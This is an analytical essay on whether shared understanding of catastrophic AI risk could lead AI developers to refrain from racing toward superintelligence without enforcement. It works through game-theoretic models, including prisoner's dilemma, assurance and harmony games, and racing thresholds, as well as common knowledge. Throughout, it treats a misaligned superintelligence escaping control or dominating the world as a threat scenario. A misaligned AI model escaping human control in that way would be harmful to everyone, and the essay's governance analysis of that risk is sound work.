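# Whether shared public understanding of catastrophic risk can coordinate AI developers without enforcement

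## The argument and the terms it uses

In the debate about advanced AI, coordination by common knowledge is the idea that developers could all refrain from building a catastrophically dangerous system because each understands the danger and knows that the others do too. No outside authority would have to punish those who went ahead. Most proposals for preventing such a system rely on laws or treaties with penalties, and many people doubt that governments could agree on these in time or apply them everywhere. If shared understanding could replace enforcement, or even much of it, prevention would be easier than it looks.

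Only a few companies could build such a system soon. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Chinese companies are not far behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The companies compete for customers and investors. They also compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at essentially all mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The first to succeed might gain a lasting economic and military lead. A lot of money already depends on the outcome. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for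 safety slowdown*, links roughly 40% of the stock market to expectations about AI.

Some of the people running these companies also say that what they are building could end in disaster. Scher and colleagues cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They also cite Musk, who has indicated that he takes part in its development because he believes it would happen without him. The argument from common knowledge is aimed at Musk's reasoning.

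### Stopping at the red light

Karl von Wendt, a German science-fiction writer who also blogs about AI risk, set out the argument in a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Coordination by common knowledge to prevent uncontrollable AI*. He starts from the common objection that regulators cannot reach everyone and a single group could build uncontrollable AI alone, so somebody will.

Von Wendt replies that people coordinate through more than rules. Drivers stop at red lights partly because running them is wrong and may bring a fine. But he thinks it matters more that drivers expect each other to obey the signals, so that someone with a green light can cross without fear. He believes most people would stop even without fines. Developers could refrain in the same way, provided the leaders of the top companies all knew that continuing the race would probably lead someone to build a misaligned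 system (one whose goals conflict with human ones) that nobody could control, and knew that the others knew this too. They would also have to believe that prevention is possible. A developer who thinks such a system is inevitable has no reason to hold back, and von Wendt warns that this belief could be self-fulfilling.

He makes two concessions that narrow the claim considerably. First, the overlap between the people who want to build such a system and the people who are able to "must be precisely zero". Second, he thinks shared understanding can reduce the number who want to, but regulation is needed to keep down the number who can, for instance by tracking the specialised chips used to train AI and perhaps restricting access to computing power. So even the idea's main advocate does not expect understanding to restrain the whole world, and hopes only that it will restrain the few leading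 organisations.

Von Wendt argues informally. Written out step by step, the argument needs six premises:

1. Once developers understand the danger, each prefers to refrain if the others do.
2. The danger can become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.
3. Common knowledge then brings about joint restraint and does not merely permit it.
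4. The restraint survives private information and disagreement about the danger.
5. The restraint survives a few actors who are willing to take the risk.
6. The expectation that others will refrain lasts without a punisher.

Von Wendt moves from shared knowledge to joint restraint in half a sentence, so the step is easy to miss. He writes that common knowledge helps through "knowing that others know the same and will act accordingly". Knowing that others see the danger is different from knowing how they will act. Two rivals can each be certain that the other fears the AI and still expect the other to build it, because fear of losing the race is a reason to build.

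His own list of obstacles casts doubt on several of the other premises. He says that nobody understands well what makes an AI uncontrollable, that developers may be overconfident or may not realise they are about to release such a system, and that the number of people with access to the technology could grow fast. His reasons for hope include that almost no one wants to destroy the world, and that restraint requires no sacrifice because not building the system gives up nothing anyone already has. That last reason is hard to reconcile with another of his obstacles, the huge profits available from an AI that is almost, but not quite, uncontrollable. If those profits are available right up to a threshold that nobody can locate, staying well below it means forgoing a lot of money, and even a developer with no wish to destroy anything has a motive to move closer.

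### Four small games

How much it helps to know that a rival is holding back depends on what each side would want to do with that knowledge. Game theorists represent such situations with tables that show what each player gets from every combination of choices. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is player A's payoff and the second is player B's. How the payoffs rank matters much more than their exact values.

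The basic term is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Take two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment, with some illustrative numbers:

| | B goes | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A goes and B waits, neither gains by switching, because B would cause a crash and A would only lose time. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the game has two equilibria, and the traffic light shows both drivers which one to follow. This is why red lights need so little policing on a busy road. On an empty road, a driver facing a red light has no crash to fear, and only habit, conscience or a camera gives them a reason to stop. A developer who learns that every rival has stopped is in some respects in the same position as that driver.

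In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by Ikaxas, a LessWrong user who teaches philosophy, illustrates this with the building of nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has them when its rival does not can take 2 from that rival.

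| | B refrains | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. A therefore builds either way, even if certain that B will refrain. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and get −1 each, when both could have had 0 by refraining. Both building is the only Nash equilibrium.

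Ikaxas gets a different game from *firing* the weapons. Suppose each side can always retaliate, but a first strike weakens the retaliation somewhat.

| | B refrains | B fires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A fires** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Here A prefers to refrain if B refrains (0 against −2) and to fire if B fires (−4 against −5). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to match the other's choice and both like joint cooperation best. Its two equilibria are peace and mutual destruction. Each side will keep the peace if it is confident enough that the other will too.

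In the harmony game, finally, each player prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. One of von Wendt's examples fits, that of people who do not climb into a tiger's cage at the zoo:

| | B stays out | B climbs in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, −10 |
| **A climbs in** | −10, 0 | −10, −10 |

Nobody stays out of the cage because others do. Understanding the danger is enough, and common knowledge adds nothing.

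Von Wendt's examples of coordination by common knowledge therefore come from quite different games, and they don't all support his conclusion. The tiger's cage needs no coordination. Money and language do depend on mutual expectation, but hardly anyone is tempted to abandon them alone. Nuclear deterrence is closer to the AI case, but restraint there depends on the threat of retaliation, which makes a first strike a losing move. The punishment would come from a rival instead of an outside authority, but it is still punishment. A developer who builds while everyone else refrains faces no such retaliation, so only the danger of the AI itself could deter them.

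Telling the games apart therefore requires asking what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the developer would continue even then. Commentators often skip this question. Axios calls the AI companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer slowing down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat, but both points are also true of an assurance game. Whether a developer would continue depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is compared with the prize, which the next section calculates.

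### Enforcement, verification and norms

People who say that an agreement on AI would need "enforcement" often mean several things at once. Strictly, enforcement means penalties that an outside authority imposes, such as fines, prison or sanctions. Verification means checking whether others comply, and a verifier may have no power to punish anyone. A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect the same of them. Fines, cameras and the habits of other drivers all influence how people drive at an ordinary city crossing, which is one reason it is hard to tell how much of the good behaviour there comes from the norm.

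Verifying AI development would itself be a large undertaking. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, propose that governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones through the supply chain and monitor their use, so that inspectors can tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Under their plan, no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. They would add enforcement to these verification measures by legally prohibiting large training runs and some kinds of research.

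The distinction matters because verification has different effects in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, verification alone doesn't help, because A will defect even if it can see that B is complying, so something has to change the payoffs. In an assurance game, seeing B comply is enough for A to comply too. Ikaxas concludes that once both sides are sure of each other, a treaty "doesn't need enforcement, strictly speaking", and that the hard part is verification and assurance. Someone can therefore think enforcement is unnecessary and still think that understanding alone is far from enough.

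### Three answers

Writers on the subject give roughly three answers to whether shared understanding could hold developers back.

The most hopeful answer is that shared understanding would be enough, or nearly enough. Besides von Wendt, the researcher Katja Grace comes closest to this view. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace points out that four of the people who seem unable to resist the race, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all say that AI poses a huge risk, and asks what would stop them from agreeing to a mutual pause. It is a fair question, but Grace expects them to work out "the verification and policing details", so the pause would still involve some enforcement. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace also doubts that going fast is clearly good for the racers themselves.

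The physicist Max Tegmark applies similar reasoning to countries. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) calls the contest between the United States and China a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. A government that understood this would restrain its own companies out of self-interest, much as governments already do when they set safety standards for drugs and aircraft. Euronews (2024) reported Tegmark's view that good rules within each country matter more than agreements between them. This first stage involves no world authority, but companies still face enforcement through binding national law.

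Hardly anyone, then, argues that shared understanding is enough by itself. The second answer, that understanding is necessary but needs verification or law beside it, has far more support, though its supporters disagree about how much to add. Ikaxas asks mainly for verification. Katzke and Futerman (2025) likewise argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma and that states would be better off cooperating to control it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), asks the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for slowing development, which the signatories say the world lacks. In an appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state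 lawmakers asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that third parties could verify, adding that this would not replace government action.

The strictest members of this camp start from almost the same premise as von Wendt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Its online supplement answers the question "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?" with "Not if they understand the threat," because a country that understood it would have no incentive to rush ahead. Yet the same page calls monitoring and enforcement necessary, up to military force, because some governments might not understand. It also concedes that a state which saw a 95% chance of great wealth and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try building superintelligence. To "understand" the threat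 here means to be nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, a much stronger belief than most AI executives profess.

The third answer is that competition overrides understanding. Two reports from RAND, an American research organisation, model the contest as a prisoner's dilemma: Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root begins with a game between the United States and China that they play once, in which mutual cooperation would yield the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), argues that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would simply carry on, given the value of the technology and the absence of any meaningful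 way to enforce a halt. (Six months later Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier".)

Ikaxas quotes two more writers on this side who go beyond appealing to competitive pressure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that governments which took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. On this view, publicising the danger of AI also publicises the advantage of leading. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, attacks the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb and not use it, but if the safety camp is right, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that refrains from building one therefore has nothing to fire back with if a rival secretly builds one and keeps control of it. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well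 above 50%, a figure that Ikaxas disputes.

An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other side will get it first. If that is accurate, the two governments already share an understanding of the risk, and it has not helped. But this fear drives defection in an assurance game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, and in an assurance game it disappears once each side can be sure that the other will cooperate. The Lowy description would therefore count decisively against von Wendt only if the two governments would build the technology even without a rival to fear.

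## When the danger itself makes restraint the better choice

Von Wendt's first premise is that a developer who understands the danger will refrain if its rivals do. Ikaxas's August 2026 post models this choice with simple arithmetic, which readers can redo with other numbers.

### A threshold of 10%

Two developers each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Winning is worth W, and losing is worth −W. A catastrophe is worth D, a large negative number, to both of them. If nobody builds, both get 0. The first system built causes a catastrophe with probability p, and if both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Ikaxas assumes that only the first system matters, because a superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent its completion.

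A developer that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − p and D with probability p. On average that comes to (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss without its minus sign. If it refrains like its rival, it gets 0. Building alone is therefore the worse choice once p|D| exceeds (1 − p)W, which happens when

p > W / (W + |D|).

Take a win worth 1, a loss to the rival worth −1 and a catastrophe worth −9. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. These are the payoffs:

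| | B refrains | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −1 − 8p, 1 − 10p |
| **A builds** | 1 − 10p, −1 − 8p | −9p, −9p |

If A refrains while B builds, A gets −1 with probability 1 − p and −9 with probability p, which adds up to −1 − 8p. When both build, the wins and losses cancel on average and only the catastrophe remains. Here is what a developer gets on either side of the threshold:

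| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builds, rival refrains | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Refrains, rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a developer whose rival refrains would lose 1 by building, and the game becomes an assurance game.

The threshold depends only on how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. If the two are equally large, it is 50%, so Hunter Ash's figure of "well above 50%" would be right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is less bad than winning is good. Ikaxas considers a ratio of 9 conservative, since catastrophe means losing control of the future and probably extinction. That ratio gives a threshold of 10%. The choice is still close for some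 of the people who matter most, since Amodei and Musk have put the danger at 10% or more, which is at or above that threshold.

The formula leaves out the value of losing, because a developer whose rivals have stopped can't lose to them. It also leaves out the odds of winning a race between the two developers. So the fear of falling behind, however strong, cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But it makes misplaced trust more harmful, so a developer needs more confidence in its rival before holding back.

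Losing may also be less bad than winning is good. An American company might not mind much if another American company won. If losing is worth 0 instead of −1, both developers prefer racing over joint restraint when the danger is below about 5%, so neither has a reason to agree to restraint.

### A rival who is already building

Now suppose A knows that B will build. A gets −9p by building too and −1 − 8p by refraining, so building is better by 1 − p, which is positive whenever p is below 1. Even if the danger is 90%, A gets −8.1 by building and −8.2 by refraining.

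A race between two developers remains an equilibrium too, even when both understand exactly what they are risking. If B races, its system exposes A to the same danger whether or not A joins in, and joining gives A an even chance of winning if all goes well. A large danger therefore makes joint restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted the same possibility in a footnote to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*: a company could win with a system that it considers worse than building nothing, provided it thinks a rival's system would have been worse still.

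The result depends on A's entry adding no danger of its own, which is doubtful because racing developers may cut corners. If B's system has a 20% chance of being catastrophic when B builds alone, A gets −2.6 by staying out. If A joins, it gets −9 times the probability of catastrophe in a race. Staying out is therefore better if the race raises that probability above about 29%.

The loser's system might also cause a catastrophe after the winner's has turned out safe. Let r be the probability that a misaligned second system does so, and suppose that the two systems fail independently. A then does better to stay out even against a racing rival when

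p > W / (r|D|).

With the same payoffs as before, the danger must be above 11% if a misaligned second system is certain to cause a catastrophe (r = 1), and above 22% if the chance is one half (r = 0.5). Above those thresholds, the developers are in a harmony game, and neither needs assurance about what the other will do. If r is below one ninth, no level of danger is enough.

Independence is a generous assumption, though, because the leading companies use similar methods and their systems may well fail together. If the first failure has already ruined the world, a second does little further harm. A high r is also hard to reconcile with the usual reason for racing, since someone who expects the first superintelligence to dominate everything that comes after it must think that r is low.

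### A pause that somebody can still win

A more detailed model does find a point at which pausing is best whatever the rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe two states, a leader and a laggard, that each decide whether to race or pause. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.) They use these quantities:

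- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, A, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. (The authors write it as W.)
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. It can exceed 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can.
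- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A state that wins by racing therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Each state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − A if it loses safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the two states are equal. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

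Take two equal states, with σ = 0.1 and a winner who takes everything. B is then 1.5, and racing against a pausing rival improves a state's odds from 1 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, a chance of 82%. Its payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.1226C |
| **Race** | 0.695 − 0.1226C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Comparing the two entries in the first column shows that a state prefers to match its rival's pause once C exceeds about 1.6. In other words, joint pausing becomes stable when a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The second column gives a much higher figure for pausing against a racing rival, about 8.9. Roussel and colleagues derive the general formulas. If L is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it matches a pause when

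C ≥ A(1 − e^(−B))L / (1 − s) − 1,

and pauses whatever the rival does when

C ≥ sA(e^B − 1)L / (1 − s) − 1.

These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, C is too low to stop either state from racing. In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, C is so high that both pause regardless. As C rises, two equal states move from Preemption to Trust at 1.6 and from Trust to Safe Harmony at 8.9. The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when the states are unequal, because in it the laggard races even though the leader pauses.

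The running example falls in the Trust world. On Roussel and colleagues' scale, where a loss is 0 and a win is 1, its catastrophe payoff is −4, so C is 4. In both models, players with these payoffs would refrain together but not alone.

The thresholds move a lot with the inputs, so it is hard to read much into any single figure. If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then has less effect on who wins. If the winner takes only 70% of the advantage, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The second result suggests that sharing the gains could help as well as fear, since a smaller potential catastrophe is enough to hold back rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success.

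In these formulas, "pausing" means slow, completely safe development that still ends in superintelligence. When both states pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's system is perfectly safe. A state that pauses against a racing rival still wins 18% of the time, and each time it does, the world avoids a risky system. If a pausing state could not win against a racing one, but a joint pause were still worth 0.5, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.3. The second would disappear, and racing would always be the best reply to racing, as in Ikaxas's result.

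Roussel and colleagues leave for later work some questions that matter to von Wendt. They treat C as a fact that both states share, and suggest that future models include what each state believes about C and what it knows about the other's beliefs. They also consider only two players, and expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that the world is moving in the right direction because experts, the public and governments see uncontrolled AI as increasingly dangerous. It cites the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which has more than 30,000 signatures, the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries later that year, and the founding of several AI safety institutes. This evidence, mostly from 2023 and 2024, shows that people worry about AI, but not what they would give up to avoid the danger.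 The essay concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. American rhetoric has hardly softened since. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though they also think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

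### Models that favour racing

Other modellers reach more pessimistic conclusions, often because of what they leave out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

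In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues also study what happens when teams know more.) A team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to beat the others, which matters more the more it hates to lose, but it also runs a slightly greater risk of disaster if it wins. With n teams and enmity e, the two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. If μ = 1, two teams with full enmity (e = 1) choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% risk of disaster. With half that enmity, they choose complete safety. Five teams with full enmity face an 80% risk.

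This explains well how rivals wear down each other's caution, and so why p might be high. But it is an incomplete test of the first premise, because the teams cannot choose not to build, and a disaster is never worse for them than a hated rival's victory. In Ikaxas's model, treating catastrophe and losing as equally bad raises the threshold from 10% to 50%.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND allow for a larger catastrophe and, despite their report's title, find a prisoner's dilemma only when the catastrophe's cost to each country is less than what a country gains by accelerating. Their two countries, one of which is certain to reach AGI, choose between a baseline pace, which carries no catastrophic cost, and an accelerated one, which imposes a cost on both. For example, suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 4, and that accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's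 chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating then gains it 30% of the difference between 10 and 4, or 1.8. If the shared cost is less than 1.8, both accelerate, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, they are in an assurance game, as in Ikaxas's model, though Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

In Abraham and colleagues' second model, countries earn something in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose it has a 10% chance of arriving each round, so that on average nine rounds of earnings come first. Suppose also that the shared cost exceeds the gain from coming first by 1. That would be enough for joint restraint in a one-off game, but here a country does better to accelerate alone if doing so earns it more than an extra one ninth, about 0.11, per round. Abraham and colleagues leave open which pace earns more before AGI arrives. For AI companies it is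 probably the faster one, since their customers pay for better models now. The model makes precise the problem with von Wendt's claim that restraint costs nothing, because steady profits on the way to a dangerous system can outweigh a fear that would have stopped anyone from building it in one step.

Root, also at RAND, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition fiercer. Root finally adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, and conditions for cooperation may then appear. So neither RAND report contradicts the idea that a large enough danger changes the players' incentives.

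Leopold Aschenbrenner instead bases his case for racing on how much there is to win. He wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a military advantage so decisive that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, restraint is the better choice once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If dominance makes winning so valuable that catastrophe is only 3 times as bad, that threshold rises to 25%.

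In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's assumption for the sake of argument and use it to argue against racing. They argue that losing control of a system that could defeat the armies of great powers would be ruinous. Such a system would also give its owner a decisive lead only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. So anyone who raises their estimate of the value of winning for this reason should also raise their estimates of the probability and severity of catastrophe. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, although it does not show that the danger rises as fast as the value of winning.

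### What states fear and what companies fear

To illustrate the trust dilemma between states, Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for joint cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice if the other side is more than about 11% likely to cooperate. This low threshold matters for their policy advice because it means inspectors could miss many violations without undermining an agreement. They also think such a treaty would probably need no enforcement.

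The paper also gives an example of a state that understands the danger and builds anyway. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, ending in either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. A state that cares only about its survival will build, since 10% is less than 20%. With the same 10% risk of losing control, it would refrain if it put the chance of China building below 10%.

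Of the three dangers that Katzke and Futerman say make racing unattractive, only loss of control comes from the AI itself. Another is that a rival might attack before the project is finished, and they suggest that the prospect of such a conflict "may be enforcement enough". Restraint would then rest on a threat of punishment, as in nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that the threat is credible. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research while superintelligence remains theoretical, though they think either might risk it once a rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that even a controlled superintelligence would concentrate power and could end democracy in the country that built it. That would harm citizens, but a leader who expected to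 hold the power might see it as one of the benefits of winning.

Mutual fear of attack cannot restrain OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither company expects the other to bomb its data centres. But companies answer to courts, customers and regulators, which make ordinary carelessness expensive. Askell and colleagues suggest that this is why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, despite the value of reaching the market early.

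Such incentives fail in a catastrophe. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may give too little weight to disasters so large that it could never pay for the damage. A company worth 1 today that hopes to gain 10 by winning can lose only the 1, however many people are harmed. If it cared only about money, it would build alone until the chance of catastrophe reached 10/11, or about 91%. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat a purely profit-seeking company as a worst case. They do not think real companies are like that, because their leaders and employees care about what their products do. Those people would also be among the victims of an AI catastrophe. The first premise therefore depends on individuals letting their own fears and scruples influence company decisions.

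Askell and colleagues also set out when a company will cooperate, by which they mean investing enough in safety, with development still going on. It compares what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from defecting, weighing each outcome by how likely the other company is to cooperate. Five things help:

- high trust that the other will cooperate
- a large shared gain if both do
- little exposure if only one does
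- little advantage in exploiting the other's cooperation
- a large shared loss if neither cooperates

A greater danger changes three of the five factors in the choice between building and refraining. With the running example's payoffs, raising p from 5% to 20% lowers the advantage of building alone from 0.5 to −1 and worsens the result of a race from −0.45 to −1.8. Both changes favour restraint. But exposure also grows, because a developer that refrains alone now gets −2.6 instead of −1.4. On balance the greater danger favours restraint, but publicising it does not directly increase trust, and Askell and colleagues think it may matter a great deal that companies know they share a concern.

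### When winning is worth almost anything

All these thresholds rise with the value of winning, which could be enormous for an individual because a superintelligence might cure ageing. Suppose someone expects to live another 25 years, thinks a safe superintelligence would add 1,000, and cares only about the length of their own life. They would lose 25 years in a catastrophe and gain 1,000 from a success, so if the choice is between building now and never building, they should build unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1,000/1,025, or about 98%. Ikaxas doubts that heads of government think this way but grants that heads of AI companies very well might. Caring about humanity's long-term future doesn't settle the matter in favour of caution either. A catastrophe would destroy that whole future, but a developer who won could shape it according to its own values, so both W and |D| become astronomically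 large.

People who want a longer life, however, can get it without winning, because a rival's safe superintelligence would cure ageing just as well unless the rival kept the cure to itself. They want somebody to build soon and have little reason to care who does. If losing is worth as much to them as winning, they gain nothing by joining a race that a rival has already started. Below the threshold, they would still want the system built, so knowing that a rival would refrain gives them no reason to do the same.

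The 98% also comes from comparing building now with never building. Suppose developers could wait ten years and then build safely, and our imaginary person has a 5% chance of dying in the meantime. This person should wait if the chance of catastrophe from building today is above 5%, because waiting carries a 5% chance of missing the longer life. That is lower than the 10% threshold in the running example, even though this person is entirely selfish and values winning far more. Someone who expects to die during the wait, or who thinks ten more years would teach researchers little about controlling such a system, still has a selfish reason to build at once.

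## The difference between everyone knowing and common knowledge

At a danger of 20%, each developer in the running example prefers to do whatever its rival does, build or refrain, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Von Wendt relies on common knowledge to settle those expectations. His argument requires that the danger become common knowledge (premise 2) and that developers who share that knowledge refrain because of it (premise 3).

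### Telling people what they can already see

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it, even if each believes that nobody else does. If everyone also knows that everyone knows it, it is second-order mutual knowledge. If everyone knows that as well, it is third-order mutual knowledge, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it is mutual knowledge of every order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses a puzzle to show that higher orders of knowledge can change what people do. Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have eaten barbecued ribs, and all three have sauce on their faces. Each can see the others' faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. All three reason perfectly, and they know this about each other.

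Nobody moves at the first ring. A lone messy diner would have seen two clean faces and wiped their own, so everyone now knows that at least two are messy. Nobody moves at the second ring either. If exactly two were messy, each of them would have seen only one messy face, realised that their own was the second, and wiped it. Everyone now knows that all three are messy, so they all wipe their faces at the third ring.

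Without the announcement they would have sat there indefinitely, although each of them could already see two messy faces. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge in a way that explains why. Two possible states of the world are linked if somebody cannot tell them apart, and a fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that a chain of these links can reach from the actual one. Before the cook speaks, Cathy cannot rule out that only Jennifer and Mark are messy. If that were so, Jennifer could not rule out that only Mark is, and if *that* were so, Mark could not rule out that nobody is. The chain reaches a state with three clean faces, so it is not common knowledge that anyone is messy until the announcement removes the link to that state.

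The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how people can have common knowledge without working through infinitely many orders of knowledge. They need a public event that everyone notices and that shows everyone that the others have noticed it too. They must also all draw the same conclusion from it and know that the others will. The higher orders then follow by implication, even if no one thinks them through. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because people can share a belief in this way even if it is false.

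Suppose the heads of the leading AI companies all attend a public hearing at which scientists present evidence of a 20% chance of catastrophe. Everyone's having seen the evidence is then common knowledge, but the danger becomes common knowledge only if everyone in the room draws the same conclusion and knows that the others do. If one executive suspects that a rival finds the evidence overblown, the danger is not common knowledge among them.

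### How sure a developer has to be

A developer may not need anything as strong as common knowledge, depending on how much doubt about its rival it can tolerate. The payoffs in the running example determine how much that is.

Refraining costs a developer the same amount whatever its rival does. If the rival refrains, the developer gives up a win worth 1, which it would have had with probability 1 − p. If the rival builds, it exchanges an even race for certain defeat. With no catastrophe the race is worth 0 on average and defeat is worth −1, so it again gives up 1 with probability 1 − p. The benefit of refraining is 9p, the expected harm from a catastrophe. But the developer gets this benefit only if the rival refrains too, since otherwise the rival's system brings the same danger. If q is the probability that the rival refrains, refraining is therefore at least as good as building when 9pq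 ≥ 1 − p, or

q ≥ (1 − p) / (9p).

This is the required assurance, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which a developer does better by also showing restraint. For other payoffs, it equals (1 − p)W / (p|D|).

| Danger (p) | Required assurance |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

When the danger barely justifies restraint, a developer therefore needs almost complete trust in its rival. At 10%, a developer that is certain its rival will refrain does equally well by refraining or building, so any doubt makes building better. At 12%, it gains 0.2 by refraining if the rival does too and loses 0.88 if the rival builds, so it should refrain only if it thinks the rival is more than four times as likely to refrain as to build.

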